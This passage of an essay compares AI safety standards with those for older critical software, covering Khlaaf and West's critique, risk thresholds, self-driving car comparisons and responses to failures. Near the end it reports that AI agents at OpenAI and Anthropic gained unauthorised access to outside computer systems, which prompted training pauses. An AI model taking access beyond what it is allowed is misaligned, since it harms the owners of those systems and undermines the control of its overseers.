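It is harder to imagine an ordinary program in place of a frontier model, because no hand-written program can do what these models do. But if an ordinary program gave weapon-making instructions to one in 20 people who asked for them, the public would presumably object to the instructions, however the program produced them.

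### The argument that AI gets off lightly

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI is held to a laxer standard. They say nobody can call a system safe without a limit on acceptable risk for a specific use. They think the public should set that limit through legislatures, regulators and expert consultation, as they believe it largely did for earlier American safety-critical systems.

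They argue that AI developers have taken over this decision. With no agreed limit, a developer can choose both the tests and the passing score. Developers and their supporters often say that competition with China leaves no time to do more. Khlaaf and West reply that Starr worked during the arms race with the Soviet Union and still wanted risk limits to reflect public values.

Khlaaf and West's other complaint is about terminology. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a limit already set. Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by referring to a robustness "target set based on a safety case". This is like measuring how much weight a bridge can hold and then making that the required strength. Khlaaf and West also criticise safety cases that aim to show a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or stating how unlikely the catastrophe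 must be.

In computer security, "red-teaming" means staging a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether its staff detect it and how they respond. AI developers use the term for trying to make a model produce harmful outputs, which they then train it to avoid. Khlaaf and West consider this closer to stress-testing, but say it lacks the specific setting that would make the results meaningful. An official who sees "red-teaming" or "safety case" in a report may think the system has passed tests that were never run.

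Khlaaf and West fear the consequences most in military systems. The US Defense Department created Task Force Lima to develop a way to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. They say it tested the models' general capabilities instead of using established safety methods, and ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". A high score on puzzles would not show that a model was fit to identify targets. They contrast the task force's approach with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

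There is good evidence that a risk limit is missing, and Levy and Perl also found none in the main AI frameworks. The claim that developers use old terms for weaker methods is convincing in the case of DeepMind's target. But changing a term's definition doesn't prove that the test is weaker, since a developer could still red-team a model very thoroughly.

This account is too favorable to the older industries. Civil nuclear power had public safety goals, but aviation's one-in-a-billion target rests partly on an arbitrary assumption by regulators, and the public has never seen a risk limit for NORAD's computers. AI developers therefore lack a constraint that only the best-regulated makers of critical software had.

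The stated standard for military AI may be the same as for other military software. The Defense Department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, defines levels of acceptable risk, and Khlaaf and West want evaluators to preserve such standards for AI. So they object mainly to the standard applied in practice. To prove a double standard, they would need to show that a conventional program for the same job, such as recommending targets, had to pass tests that an AI did not, but they do not make that comparison.

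Khlaaf and West also refuse to judge AI by average human performance. They argue that AI fails differently and less predictably than people, and that safety analysis is about the harm from failures, not how well a system does a person's job. This is reasonable for a reactor's shutdown system, which no person could replace, but less convincing for a car. If a self-driving car does not take a passenger home, a human driver probably will, so how many people human drivers kill is surely relevant.

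Much of the dispute comes from comparing AI with different things. Noema compares self-driving cars with human drivers, while Khlaaf and West compare AI with certified equipment. Both could be right, because a system can be held to a stricter standard than a person and a looser one than an aircraft's flight controls.

### What developers can reply

One reply is that a general-purpose model has no fixed job, so no one can give it a failure rate as they would a valve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes close to this position. It notes that some industrial risks are closely tied to a harm, such as illness after a chemical spill, whereas AI risks may be tied to a capability or a field of knowledge. It also finds no single method of setting limits that suits every industry.

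This is a good defence of a model that a company has just released to the public. It fails once an army puts the model into a targeting system, because someone can then assess how well it works for targeting. Khlaaf and West ask for this kind of assessment.

It may be possible to calculate the risk of even a general model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* points out that other industries have dealt with long chains of causes. The FDA, for example, considers how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely the malfunction is to harm a patient, and how many patients use the device. A regulator could similarly estimate how often a model gives dangerous advice and how many people ask, but its estimate of how likely someone is to act on the advice would be little better than a guess.

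That leads to a second reply, that developers often cannot show that they meet a numerical limit. Butler and Finelli's calculations support this, although they wrote about conventional software. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts a role for numerical limits, but not as the only test of whether a frontier model is acceptable. It also suggests consulting the public about where to set them.

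British nuclear regulation divides the risk a plant poses to a member of the public into three ranges instead of setting a single limit. A risk of death above one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI developer with an uncertain estimate could at least say which range the risk probably falls into.

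The difficulty of proving a failure rate is a good reason not to demand one, but it does not give developers the right to choose their own criteria. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme sets no failure rate, but the Navy decides what evidence a shipyard must provide. A legislature could likewise decide what evidence AI developers must provide.

A developer could also reply that early critical software had no public risk limits either. No one prominent seems to defend this reply, but the history partly supports it. Nobody outside AECL set a failure rate for the Therac-25's software, and the Air Force accepted the 427M although it was deficient. But the reply is a weak defence of AI developers. AECL chose its own figures and no outsider checked them before patients died, which is the arrangement Khlaaf and West warn about.

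### Whether the old standard was too low

The failures of older software can support a third view, that the old standard was too low and both AI and conventional software should now meet a higher one. On this view, neither an AI developer nor the maker of a conventional system could use NORAD's testing of software on live warning computers as an excuse.

The surveys offer some support for this. The Korean and Chinese participants wanted self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers, but they also wanted human drivers to be much safer than they are. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people said the risk from motor vehicles would have to be five to eight times lower to be acceptable. The apparent double standard may partly reflect dissatisfaction with existing risks, which people can express more easily about a technology not yet part of their lives.

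The main objection is that a higher standard can lead to more deaths if it delays something safer. In 2017, Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated how many people would die under different policies for self-driving cars. According to Shariff and colleagues, Kalra and Groves found that allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Part of this estimated benefit depends on the assumption that the cars improve faster if more of them are on the road. The estimate would be too optimistic if early accidents frightened people away, which Shariff and colleagues consider a real danger.

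Bruce Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* answers such calculations with the argument that a carmaker should not be able to dismiss deaths by pointing to the ones human drivers would have caused, just as a drug company cannot avoid the rules for clinical trials by arguing that cancer patients would die anyway. Schneier finds the arguments on both sides compelling. The comparison with drugs is strongest on consent, because pedestrians, unlike patients in a trial, have not agreed to be exposed to the experiment. But drug regulators also consider the harm from doing nothing, since they tolerate worse side effects when the disease is deadly.

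Raising the standard only for new systems can also keep worse ones in use. The replacement for NORAD's obsolete computers was already running years late. If officials had demanded near-perfection from the replacement and nothing from the old computers, the country would have relied on the old ones even longer. The third view is therefore most convincing if existing systems must meet the higher standard too, or at least if regulators compare a new system with the one it would replace.

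### What happens after a failure

Strictness also includes what happens to a system after it fails, and this has differed greatly. After the false alarms, NORAD kept its 427M warning system in use while making repairs.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work after their AI agents had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models, and the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI stopped training its latest models again, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

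The AI companies seem to have reacted more strictly than NORAD did, even though NORAD's errors concerned nuclear war. This is poor evidence of a double standard, because the systems had different tasks. A company that pauses training loses time and money, whereas the United States would have lost its central analysis of missile warnings if NORAD had switched off its computers.

The pauses were also voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic decided when to stop and for how long. OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. By contrast, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after its second fatal crash, and Boeing could not end the grounding itself. The AI companies were treated more leniently in that they controlled the consequences they faced, though their incidents were also far less deadly.

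A closer match for the AI incidents is a conventional program that got out of control. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a hand-written program that copied itself onto thousands of computers, much faster than he had intended, and a federal court convicted him of a crime. The cases are not identical, because his program spread across the live internet, while the AI companies were running tests or training. Still, the fact that he had written the code by hand did not lead the authorities to treat him more leniently.

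What happens after a failure probably depends more on how much people rely on the system than on whether it uses AI. A laboratory can pause a training run because nobody needs the unfinished model yet. If a government came to rely on an AI for attack warnings, it would probably keep the AI running after a false alarm, as the US government did with the 427M. It would therefore have to apply strict standards before putting the AI into service, because it might not be able to pause it afterwards.
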